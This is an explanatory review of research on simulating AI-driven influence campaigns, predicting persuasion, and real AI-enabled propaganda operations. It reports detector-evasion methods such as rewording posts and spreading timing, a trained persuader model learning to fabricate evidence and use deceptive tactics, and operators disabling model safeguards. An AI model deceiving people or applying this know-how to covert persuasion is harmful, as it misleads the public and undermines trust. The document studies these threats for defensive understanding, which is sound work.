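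Sympathetic ordinary users adopted the hashtag quickly, often by resharing the first operator post they interacted with. More than 80 per cent had adopted it after seeing ten operator posts. Users on the other side took longer. Better coordination brought the operators more reshares, but they got about the same number of comments and their audience was no more diverse.

### A small-town election

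*A Simulation System Towards Solving Societal-Scale Manipulation* (Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated election in a fictional town, Storhampton. The candidates were Bill, who promised tax breaks for local industry, and Bradley, who promised environmental regulation. The team set up a real server running Mastodon, an open-source social network, and gave the agents playing the townspeople accounts on it. The software surveyed the agents every simulated half hour about whom they liked and how they would vote.

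In one version, an agent called Glenn had the goal of winning support for Bill through manipulation, including disinformation. In a town of 20, Bradley's early lead over Bill vanished within about five half-hour steps. In a town of 100, Glenn made little difference. The team suggests that the effect was diluted and that the number of manipulators would have to grow with the population. The evidence is weak because each condition seems to have been run only once, and Bradley also lost his lead in the version without Glenn, though more slowly.

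Dilution still matters when interpreting the other experiments, because attackers make up a large share of their simulated populations. *IO Factory* has one operator for every ten civilians, and by the end about half of the civilians had interacted with an operator's account. A fifth of Orlando and colleagues' agents were operators, and He and colleagues added 80 attackers to a population of 200 agents. The operators in a covert campaign on a national platform would normally be a much smaller share of the population, and their posts would compete with everything else people read.

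A year later, *SandboxSocial* (Touzel, Sarangi and colleagues, 2025) developed the system into a more general tool. An agent opens Mastodon as an app on a simulated phone, reads its feed, and decides whether to post, follow someone or do something else. The software can also turn images into written impressions from the agent's point of view. The personas are summaries of real Reddit users' posts. A news account, the *Storhampton Gazette*, posts adapted versions of real headlines, and the researcher can have a language model slant them towards one of the candidates.

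The researcher can also attach survey questions, which agents answer at every step, and then examine the agents' plans, posts and answers on a dashboard. Touzel and colleagues intend the simulator for developing defences against influence campaigns. They advise using it to build intuition and find scenarios that deserve further study, and caution against expecting it to match the real world.

### How persuasion passes from agent to agent

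An influence operation does better if ordinary users repeat its message, because others then hear it from someone they know. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) tests how much this matters among language-model agents, using 4,400 simulations on five follower networks of 18 to 42 accounts each. The networks came from Twitter, with the users' identities and posts removed. In half of the runs, one agent argued for a policy statement. In the other half, a second agent argued against it. Over ten rounds, the remaining agents could post, comment, repost or do nothing.

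After each round, the software asked every agent a question with seven possible answers, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and recorded the probability the model gave each one. The agent's opinion is the average of the answers, scored from 0 to 1 and weighted by those probabilities. For example, an agent split evenly between the fourth answer (worth 0.5) and the sixth (worth 0.83) has an opinion of 0.67. This measure can detect small shifts in opinion that a single chosen answer would hide.

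The researchers then estimated how much an agent's opinion moved with each extra post it saw, separating posts that came directly from a persuader from those relayed by another agent. When two persuaders competed, each direct post was associated with a shift of between 0.0025 and 0.0069 towards its author's side, depending on the model and the side. With about 50 direct posts from each side over a run, this adds up to between a sixth and a third of the scale. Relayed posts usually had a much weaker association. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, for which posts relayed from the opposing persuader had about as strong an association as direct ones.

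When there was only one persuader, most agents in the sparser networks moved towards it, but the estimates for both direct and relayed posts were close to zero. When persuaders competed, relaying had a measurable association with opinion change, but it was usually small. The paper's title therefore overstates its findings. These correlations also may not be causal, because an agent's position in the network determined both what it saw and the opinion it started with.

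The agents rarely said that they had changed their minds. Only 0.18 per cent of their messages reversed a position, and 12.4 per cent softened one, even though the probabilities shifted considerably. A monitor that read only the posts would miss most of that shift, as would a simulation like He and colleagues', which infers opinions from posts.

The second finding is that when two persuaders competed, the agents' average opinions ended up close to the model's own. The researchers had asked the model for its opinion on the statement before each simulation, without giving it a persona or a feed. Touzel and colleagues had suspected a similar effect in Storhampton, where Bradley's early lead may have reflected a left-leaning bias in the language model. A simulated campaign can look strong or weak simply because it pushes with or against the model's default opinion.

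### Finding a campaign when its members are known

Simulated campaigns have a clear advantage for detection research because the researcher knows exactly which accounts belong to the campaign. On a real platform, investigators mostly know about operations already caught, and a detector tested on those may miss the rest.

*TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) studies influence campaigns on Telegram, where channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's messages. The researchers collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels that covered the war in Gaza and the war between Israel and Iran. They then invented campaigns of 5 to 20 channels. Each campaign channel copied the style of a real one, posted ordinary commentary as cover, and pushed a fictional story several times a day. They inserted these campaigns first into the collected messages and then into a simulation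 of 100 of the channels.

Each detector's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen campaign channel as more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Against the real messages, a detector that looked for identical text scored 1 when the campaign copied and pasted its posts, but only 0.36 to 0.53 when a language model reworded each one. A detector for synchronised posting scored at least 0.95 when the channels posted within five minutes of one another, and no better than about 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. An operator can make both changes with very little effort or expense.

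Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. It gave a score of 1.00 against every campaign that posted its story four times a day, including those that mixed English and Russian. Quieter campaigns, with one vague claim a day, mostly went undetected. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. A threshold low enough to catch 80 per cent of the channels in the hardest campaign to detect also flagged 17 per cent of the real channels. These false alarms included 30 per cent of the channels that Antonakaki and Ioannidis class as alternative geopolitics and none of the Israeli ones.

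Every detector failed inside the simulation. The detector that compares meanings scored about 0.6, although it had found the same kind of campaign perfectly among real messages. Campaign channels were harder to spot partly because they posted more cover material in the simulation, but the main problem was the ordinary channels. Every agent was reacting to the same news through the same language model, so the ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, which made the whole population look like a coordinated campaign.

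Some ordinary agents also repeated the fictional stories in their own words after seeing them. In two runs of one campaign, they wrote 46 and 31 such posts in a week, and the detector flagged many of these agents as members of the campaign. A detector could likewise mistakenly flag real people who believe a false story and share it.

This result is a problem for researchers who hope to collect warning signs from simulations alone. How far coordinated accounts stand out depends on how varied the other accounts are, and simulated users can be far less varied than real ones. Orlando and colleagues found that their operators' posts were much more alike than ordinary users' posts, but this difference may not hold on a real platform. Researchers can avoid the problem by inserting a synthetic campaign into real messages, and they will still know which accounts belong to the campaign.

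### The case for simulating attacks

These experiments can show how a campaign might work under stated assumptions. A researcher can stop the operators from knowing who their teammates are, change who sees their posts, or withdraw the operators halfway through, while keeping everything else the same, which would be nearly impossible on a live platform. The experiments can also suggest what investigators should look for, if someone then checks those signals against real data. They can't show how many people a campaign would persuade, because no people took part. The lift of 0.336 came from a formula applied to a language model's judgments, and the 33-point swing on capitalism came from what a language model wrote after reading many posts against it.

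The main argument for this work is that attackers can experiment more freely than defenders. Touzel and colleagues point out that manipulators can try any strategy on the public and see what happens. Researchers who want to test a defence would have to manipulate people first, which research ethics generally rules out. In *SandboxSocial* they call simulations critical to "level the playing field". Allegrini, Di Paolo and colleagues (2026), in *BotVerse*, also cite the lack of consent in experiments on live platforms. Their simulator takes in live posts from the social network Bluesky but keeps its own agents' activity in a separate environment. They demonstrate it with 150 disinformation agents trying to wear down 350 sceptical ones, but don't report how many gave in.

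Another reason to simulate campaigns is that defenders who wait for good data on real AI swarms will get it only after the swarms have been operating for some time. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the risks for African democracies, notes that the components of such swarms are emerging but that nobody has yet shown fully autonomous ones to be in wide use. *IO Factory* is intended to give defenders something to practise on before that data is available.

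The argument about unequal freedom justifies the work only if someone uses the simulators to test defences, and so far that has happened less than one might expect. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested detectors and found which ones an operator could evade. The experiments by He, Orlando, Touzel and their colleagues simulate attacks without testing a countermeasure. *IO Factory* leaves moderation, counter-campaigns and inoculation (warning people about a manipulation technique in advance) to future work. In the meantime, a finding such as the value of knowing one's teammates helps someone planning a campaign as much as someone trying to stop one.

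## Whether simulated audiences predict real persuasion

Testing messages on simulated people helps a propagandist only if the messages that work on them also work on real people. Researchers have mostly studied this by asking language models to predict the results of experiments on people. The models are much better at some kinds of prediction than at others, and the difference matters to someone choosing between messages.

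### What a good prediction is worth

Suppose an operator has written 100 versions of a message. Each would shift real opinion by some amount, and these true effects follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s. A simulator gives every version a score, and r is the correlation between the scores and the true effects. If the scores follow a bell curve too, a version that scores z standard deviations above average has an expected true effect r × z × s above average. The highest of 100 scores is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so choosing that version gives:

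expected gain over a random choice ≈ 2.5 × r × s

If the average version moves opinion by 2 points on a 100-point scale and s is 1 point, choosing the top-scoring version raises the expected effect to 2.25 points when r = 0.1 and to 3.75 points when r = 0.7.

Writing more versions of a message does little to make up for weak predictions. The highest of 10,000 scores is about 3.9 standard deviations above average, so if scores correlate with real persuasion at r = 0.1, choosing the top-scoring version gains only 0.39 points. At r = 0.7, choosing the top-scoring of ten versions gains more than 1 point.

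If all the versions work about equally well, s is small and even a perfect simulator would help little. A campaigner may also be able to get part of any gain without a simulator. If their hunches correlate with the true effects at 0.3, they would gain 0.75 points by following them.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best-known favourable result comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al.), which compared GPT-4's simulated answers with 469 effects measured in 70 survey experiments on 119,330 Americans. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar et al.), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects. The correlation remained high for experiments that were not public when GPT-4's training data ended, so it was not just due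 to memorised results. GPT-4 overestimated the size of the effects, but this matters less for ranking messages.

Using 0.85 as r in the calculation above would be a mistake, because the 70 experiments covered many subjects and some of the correlation may come from knowing which kinds of experiment tend to produce large effects. An operator needs to know which of several similar messages works best on one question. Megastudies are closer to that task because they test many interventions side by side. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though similar to those of pooled expert forecasts.

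Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, correctly predicted the outcomes of 78 per cent of 276 experiments from the economics literature. Their method was less accurate on experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas, subjects a divisive campaign might well choose. Some of the correct predictions may also be due to the results appearing in the model's training data, since the experiments came from well-known publications.

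Newer models can predict results that were not available during their training. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models the published plans of economics studies and asked them to forecast the results. On 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect found in the other papers. The model's stated uncertainty was also informative, because its forecasts tended to be less accurate when it gave a wider range.

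On those same questions, the models Vivalt tested had average squared errors of 0.0299 (GPT-5.1), 0.0233 (GPT-5.5) and 0.0213 (GPT-6 Astra), compared with 0.0400 for always predicting no effect. Most of the models' improvement came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. The studies were more about economic programmes and policies than competing slogans, so it isn't clear how well the results carry over to message testing.

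Vivalt asked for the forecasts directly, without simulating participants. If direct forecasts work as well for messages, an operator may not need a synthetic audience.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Developers often check a simulator's statistical fidelity, meaning how closely its answers match those of real people. An operator choosing messages needs treatment-effect accuracy, meaning how closely the simulator predicts the change a message causes. A simulator can match people's answers well but predict these changes poorly, or the reverse.

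If support for a policy averages 60 points among people who haven't seen a message and 62 among those who have, the message's effect is 2 points. A simulator that predicts 50 and 52 gets this effect right, although both averages are 10 points too low. Another that predicts 60 and 70 is closer on both averages, but its predicted effect of 10 points is five times too large.

Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, studied how often this happens. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or nothing. They gave a language model a profile of each participant covering age, education, possessions and politics, plus the text of any message or exercise the person had received. The model predicted the person's belief in climate change, their support for climate policies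 and how many trees they would get planted by working on a task. Li and Ji tested three small, older models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku.

The models' predictions of individual answers were off by about 25 points on a 100-point scale, only 1.07 times the error of two simple regressions. Their predictions of the interventions' effects were off by about 9 points, 2.10 times the regressions' error. The regressions are a demanding comparison because they are fitted to real answers that someone testing a new message wouldn't have.

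Li and Ji then looked for better prompts using only data from people who had received no intervention, as anyone with survey data but no experiment would have to do. The prompt that produced the most realistic answers included the answers of six similar people, but it made the effect estimates worse in 8 of 9 combinations of model and outcome. For tree planting, Claude's error rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points.

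With a different prompt, the model had to infer the person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation before answering. This improved the effect estimates in 8 of 9 combinations and reduced the overall error to between 5.4 and 5.8 points, not far above that of the regressions. So even these small models could do much better than they did with the basic prompts, but anyone using the realism check to choose a prompt would have picked the wrong one.

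Li and Ji found a correlation across countries of only 0.10 between the error in simulated answers and the error in predicted effects. The r in the earlier calculation instead measures how well the models rank messages.

The models did worst on behaviour. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated with tree planting at only 0.11. Among GPT-4o-mini's simulated participants the correlation was 0.39, and the values prompt raised it to 0.75, so the simulations overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. When Li and Ji rewrote three of the interventions to argue the opposite, simulated attitudes generally shifted in the expected direction, but simulated actions showed no consistent pattern. A simulator like this might help find messages that change minds but be a poor guide to which messages make people vote or protest.

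These experiments all concerned climate change, and larger models may do better. Li and Ji replicated the main pattern in two more experiments, with 20,785 people. They still consider simulated effects useful for screening ideas before testing them on people, and a propagandist would want simulations for roughly the same purpose.

*Digital twins*, which are simulated copies of particular people, show a similar split between individuals and averages. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared about 1,200 Americans with their twins on how far different advertising practices violated their privacy. The twins' ratings had almost no correlation with those of the people they copied. But when the six practices were ranked by average rating, the twins' ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with the human one, which is about what it would be if two separate pairs of neighbouring practices had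 switched places. The practices ranged from no advertising or tracking to targeting based on behaviour, so an advertiser could probably have guessed much of the order. The twins may therefore have provided almost no uplift, even though their ranking was accurate.

What the simulated audience is asked also matters. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) notes that people's ratings of a message's persuasiveness rarely correlate with how much it changes their views. Even a simulator that reproduced those ratings perfectly could therefore have an r close to zero with actual opinion change. *IO Factory* relies on such ratings, using a language-model judge to score how persuasive a post is. Comparing the opinions of a simulated group that has read the message with those of a group that hasn't would at least measure opinion change.

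### How simulated people change their minds

Rehearsing a campaign on simulated people is useful only if they change their minds for roughly the same reasons as real people. In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) made digital twins of 341 people who had taken part in an experiment on political beliefs. In the experiment, participants rated a statement, saw other people's ratings, could revise their own, and chose whom to follow. The twins went through the same steps and saw the same ratings.

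Proma and colleagues tried 12 models. In 11 of them, the simulated twins moved towards the other people's ratings more consistently than the real participants had, and in eight the difference was statistically significant. The twins were good at predicting whom people would follow, but they predicted individual changes of mind only weakly. The personas contained little more than demographics and a short personality test, so more detailed ones might do better. But if simulated users conform too readily, a rehearsal will exaggerate what an operator can achieve by making an opinion look popular.

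*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) examines how people's views change during a conversation. The researchers had 171 people talk with GPT-5 and rate their agreement with a claim after each of its messages. In most cases GPT-5 argued against the person's view, while a control group discussed something unrelated. About half of the people whose ratings the researchers analysed in detail barely changed their ratings. The others shifted early and then moved part of the way back.

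The team then replaced the people with simulated targets. As a test, one persuader only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. Ordinary language models acting as targets shifted more in response to repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about internet censorship, repetition raised a target's score from 0.03 to 0.92, while GPT-5 left it at 0.03.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues also built a target that stores several related beliefs as probabilities and updates them by a fixed rule after each argument. GPT-5 had more effect on this target than repetition did. The researchers ranked the repeating persuader against five recent language models. It came last with the new target, but first with one kind of ordinary language-model target and second with another. An operator's choice of simulator could therefore determine which persuader looked best.

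Another language model also rated the rule-based target's conversations as more humanlike, giving them 81 out of 100, compared with 80 for real people and 65 for the plainest simulated target. But when the researchers replayed conversations and checked the outcomes against those of people who started with similar beliefs, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.143 for the rule-based target and 0.145 for the plain one. The researchers describe this comparison as a pilot.

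Simulated targets can also be too hard to persuade. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four of the nine relevant facts. It would choose the persuader's proposal if it learned a particular two of those four, but a different one if it learned them all. The persuader therefore has to find out what the target knows and wants, then reveal some facts and withhold others.

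The first target was a bot that responded only to relevant facts. OpenAI's o3 model did very well when it could see the bot's knowledge and preferences, but no better than chance when it had to ask about them. Human persuaders did moderately well in both versions. The researchers then replaced the bot with people, who first played an assigned role and later acted on their own views. o3 outperformed the human persuaders, most clearly when it could see information about the target. The methods that had failed on the bot worked on people, perhaps because people also respond to rhetoric. Someone who had screened persuaders with the bot might therefore have rejected o3.

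### Training against simulated targets

A model trained against simulated targets may learn tricks that work only on them, but some of its methods might also work on people.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of criminal trials in London between 1674 and 1913. A small model played the prosecutor and had three turns to convince a juror, played by a larger model. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims the prosecutor made up. The prosecutor's reward was the increase in the juror's stated probability of conviction.

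Before training, the smallest prosecutor model raised a stubborn juror's probability from 0.1 to 0.59. After 100 training steps, it raised it from 0.1 to 0.96. Over the same period, fabricated claims increased from about one per case to more than six, although the researchers never told the model to lie. Fabrication also increased when they tested the trained models in simulated conversations about house sales and nutrition.

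Part of the problem was that the models became worse at recognising their own fabrications as training went on. But teaching them to recognise fabrications hardly reduced their use of deceptive and coercive tactics. Giving them definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics helped at first, but the benefit faded with further training. Subtracting points for each unacceptable tactic worked better, reducing the use of these tactics by more than half. It also limited the gain in persuasiveness, which was only 27 per cent for the smallest model, compared with about 75 per cent in the original training. A propagandist has no reason to accept this smaller gain, though a company might.

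*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* describes a training method that takes fuller advantage of the target being a program. After every reply, the software privately asks the simulated person three yes-or-no questions, such as whether they are becoming more open to the proposal. It records the probability the model gives to each answer, then deletes the exchange so that it can't affect the conversation. The method rewards the persuader whenever these probabilities shift in its favor. A real person couldn't give feedback this often without noticing the questions.

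A small model trained this way got full agreement in 52.5 per cent of 120 test scenarios. The best untrained model in the comparison, Claude Haiku 4.5, got it in 25.8 per cent. The trained model learned to begin by asking about the other person's concerns, then to propose specific plans and ask for a commitment. It also reached 75 per cent agreement with targets run by one model it had not trained with, and 45 per cent with targets run by another.

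A good salesperson might follow the same sequence, so some of this skill could plausibly transfer to people. Success with several simulated targets is weak evidence that it does, because different language models share training data and may share weaknesses. In tests by Moore, Goodman and colleagues, for example, repetition worked on both kinds of ordinary language-model target. These researchers and the developers of the question-based method leave open whether such skill transfers to people.

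### Strong persuasion without a simulator

In the most demanding tests of AI persuasion on real people so far, the AI had not practised on simulated people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes these tests, four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy position, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers told the AI to rely on information, a strategy that earlier work had found effective. The human persuaders received cash bonuses for doing well, and most had time to prepare.

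The AI moved opinion by 8.2 points more than randomly chosen members of the public did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did. Elite competitive debaters came closest, 4.6 points behind, although they had helped to choose the topics. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers.

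Much of the advantage seems to come from volume. The AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants could hardly tell when a partner was giving false information. The fabrications that Wei and colleagues' model learned to produce might therefore also persuade real people, at least those who don't check them.

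*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier studies that directly compared messages by language models and people, and found essentially no average difference. Newer models and longer conversations may partly explain why more recent results are more striking. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compared four models released in 2025 with real campaign advertisements on immigration and the minimum wage, and found that all four models were more persuasive.

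These results lower the estimate of how much a simulator could help an operator. An operator who can get people to talk with a frontier model already has a strong persuader that can respond to what each person says. Message testing remains more relevant to posts and advertisements, where the operator must choose the wording in advance.

Messages also have to reach people to persuade them. The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study had signed up for it, and their political conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. When the researchers contacted them again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers also note that online messages tend to differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. That would mean a small s in the selection calculation, so an operator might gain more from better distribution than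 from better wording.

### Whether inaccuracy limits misuse

If simulators mispredict how people respond, an operator who trusts them may choose weak messages or train a model that persuades only simulated audiences. This gives some protection against careless misuse, but an operator can reduce the risk of being misled by testing the simulator's highest-rated messages on real people.

The operator could also use a simulator to cut 100 versions of a message down to ten, then test those ten on people. If the live tests are perfectly accurate, testing ten versions chosen at random gives an expected gain of about 1.5 × s. Screening first with a simulator whose r is 0.1 raises this only to about 1.7 × s. With r = 0.7, the gain is about 2.4 × s, almost as much as from testing all 100 versions on people, with 90 fewer live tests.

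Those savings could be large. If people's opinions vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, measuring one message's effect with a standard error of half a point takes about 5,000 people who see the message and 5,000 who don't. Few campaigns could afford to test every draft this way.

An operator could also use the live results to correct the simulator, since the techniques for doing so work regardless of the user's motives. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka (2026) work out when combining model predictions with human data makes an experiment more precise, and how to divide a budget between the two. They intend the method for scientists and consider it unreliable to replace people entirely with simulated answers. Li and Ji likewise recommend calibrating simulated effects against small pilot studies.

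A covert operator would have trouble getting the data needed to calibrate a simulator to predict persuasion. Real accounts produce plenty of likes, reposts and replies, but these don't show whether anyone changed their mind. A simulator calibrated on them would become better at predicting engagement, which may be enough for an operator who mainly wants attention. Calibrating it to predict belief or voting would require surveys or experiments, repeated for each audience. Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, advises checking accuracy separately for every important subgroup, because a model can be right about one and wrong about another. Madden also warns that simulated answers vary too little, which makes estimates look more precise than they are.

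Simulators' inaccuracy looks like a weak and probably temporary safeguard against their use to rank messages by average effect on attitudes. GPT-4 matched pooled expert forecasts, and newer models predict unpublished economics results fairly well. There is much less evidence that simulators can predict what particular people will do or how a crowd will react over several days, so inaccuracy remains a more serious obstacle to micro-targeting and rehearsal.

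## What real influence operations and campaign firms are known to use

In the best-documented recent influence operations, operators used language models to write posts, articles and reports to their superiors. There is no evidence in these cases that anyone tested messages or rehearsed a campaign on a simulated population, although a simulator that ranks messages well would be useful to a propagandist. The closest example is a plan in the leaked files of GoLaxy, a Chinese company.

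### GoLaxy's leaked files

A research institute affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. Defense One (2025) notes that the company appears to act in line with Beijing's security priorities, although nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control. GoLaxy advertises data gathering and public sentiment analysis, but in its internal documents it claims it can reshape public opinion on the government's behalf, according to a New York Times report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

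Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University revealed the documents in August 2025 and have since published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The best-known finding is that GoLaxy had profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. Axios reported this in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* before the documents were public, and could not verify the documents. GoLaxy denied the claims.

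Doublethink Lab, a research group in Taipei, later analysed all 399 pages. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises the lab's findings, which include a dashboard for US elections with data on every member of the 117th Congress and more than 4,000 political figures. The figure of 117 members may therefore come from confusing the number of the Congress with the number of its members.

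GoLaxy's main product is a propaganda system called GoPro. In a script for a presentation to the Academy's leaders, written soon after Hong Kong's 2020 national security law, GoLaxy describes four functions. The system tracks political events and the positions that media outlets and accounts take on them. It picks out targets, such as about 3,000 main participants and more than 100 opinion leaders among 180,000 Twitter users in Hong Kong. It helps staff write, for example by rewording one draft several ways. It also posts, comments and reposts through several hundred bot accounts designed to seem human.

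The script mentions analysing how events develop and getting feedback on results, but it doesn't describe a simulated audience. The archive also contains a design for "group analysis" software that finds real accounts matching a keyword, region or period and displays their activity, topics and follower counts. An operator could use it to learn who is in an audience, but not to predict how they would respond to a new message.

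The plan closest to a simulator concerns Taiwan. According to The Online Citizen, GoLaxy wanted to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences and generate at least 100 personas. The personas were to interact in Mandarin, Hoklo (often called Taiwanese) and English, across ten scripted scenarios, using text, photographs, audio and video. Building such personas takes much the same work as building the users of a social simulator, but these seem to have been meant for conversations with real people. They could also have served as a test audience, though The Online Citizen doesn't mention this use or report that GoLaxy finished the project.

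The company's data on Taiwan included about 23 million household registration records and 170 detailed files on politicians. Another project aimed to sort people in the news into hardliners, friendly figures, swing figures and objective ones, with at least 1,000 in each group. Such information would help an operator decide whom to target, but it would be less useful for simulating ordinary voters, because a household record doesn't contain anyone's opinions.

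Researchers disagree about how much of this GoLaxy has put into practice. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) reprinted, Goldstein and Benson wrote that the company had already deployed its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan, and they called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated". Doublethink Lab could confidently attribute only four social media accounts to GoLaxy, two of which the company's engineers had followed or befriended. Ohlberg (2026) reports in *Outsourcing Influence* that the accounts researchers found in the files were at an early stage of development and that fully autonomous systems were mostly still in testing. Some of the documents are sales pitches, so their writers had an incentive to exaggerate.

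Ohlberg places GoLaxy in a crowded Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, mostly for domestic officials whose careers can suffer when online criticism grows out of control. These officials can censor domestic discussions as well as flood them with comments, but abroad they can generally only post comments, so methods developed for the domestic market may work less well there. According to GoLaxy's own files, a more basic difficulty is producing convincing accounts in bulk without the platforms noticing. The company responded by separating devices, phone numbers and internet addresses.

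### Campaigns run by AI agents

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), published in The New York Times, reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had given language models control of real social media accounts. They used Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Hundreds of AI agents opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts and coordinated their messages. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop a model from doing this.

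The report relies heavily on US officials who spoke anonymously. These officials and the security researchers traced the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to state-backed groups and two Israeli campaigns to private companies. Frenkel and colleagues describe the campaigns as crude. Like the AI swarms that Schroeder and colleagues warned about, the systems needed little human involvement, but the reporting doesn't show that they could build a convincing false consensus.

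According to a reprint of the report, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the Iranian campaign's accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, shared memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians. Nearly 80,000 people followed them in the first half of the year. That is a substantial following for a crude campaign, but it doesn't show how many people read the posts or changed their minds.

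One of the Israeli companies was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv firm whose founders had worked for the spyware company NSO Group. Its agents commented on Israel's coming election, both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the *NYT* report, co-founder Maor Sellek replied that this was "defensive research" into how people could misuse poorly protected models. Posting on both sides is consistent with either an experiment or an attempt to inflame the debate.

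Sellek said that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents had little success in boosting engagement. If so, the wording of posts could not have mattered for about nine in ten of the accounts.

These campaigns used agents on real platforms, and the methods Frenkel and colleagues describe don't include a simulated audience. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, noted in August 2026 that automated systems could now adapt content as well as produce and distribute it. Systems that control live accounts can use feedback from real users to do this.

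Operators also test ideas by hand. In June 2026, OpenAI described operators of Chinese origin "testing narratives" against building data centres in the United States, using live posts that played on existing worries about energy prices. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own activity. A related campaign falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had leaked. OpenAI reported separately that most of that campaign's posts got little or no engagement. Weak live tests like these are inexpensive and carry little risk, since few people notice them.

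### A think tank and seven fake journalists

The operations with the widest known reach used older methods. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned accounts behind a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one aimed mainly at readers interested in the US-Iran war.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), it presented itself as a specialist in the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Its local employees wrote much of its published material themselves and apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, but according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and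 Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors.

In one of those reports, the operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one of the events took place. After a Polish outlet covered it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland.

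OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation's material spreads beyond its own accounts. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI put the Russian operation in Category 5, the first it had disrupted at that level. None of the five operations in OpenAI's May 2024 report scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*.

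The scale measures spread, so an operation can score highly without persuading anyone. The Russian operation got its rating because the Polish politician responded, but he may have held the same views before he heard about the school. The operators' own reports of success are also unreliable. OpenAI found that they sometimes took credit for events they had nothing to do with, presumably to impress their superiors. A simulator calibrated on such reports would overestimate the effect of propaganda.

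The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to pitch and polish long articles in their names. Small outlets around the world published almost 100 of the articles, including at least 21 in the Middle East Monitor. Another piece appeared in the community section of Daily Kos, where anyone can post without prior review, so not every placement involved deceiving an editor. OpenAI thought the operation looked like the work of a commercial firm but could not identify the firm.

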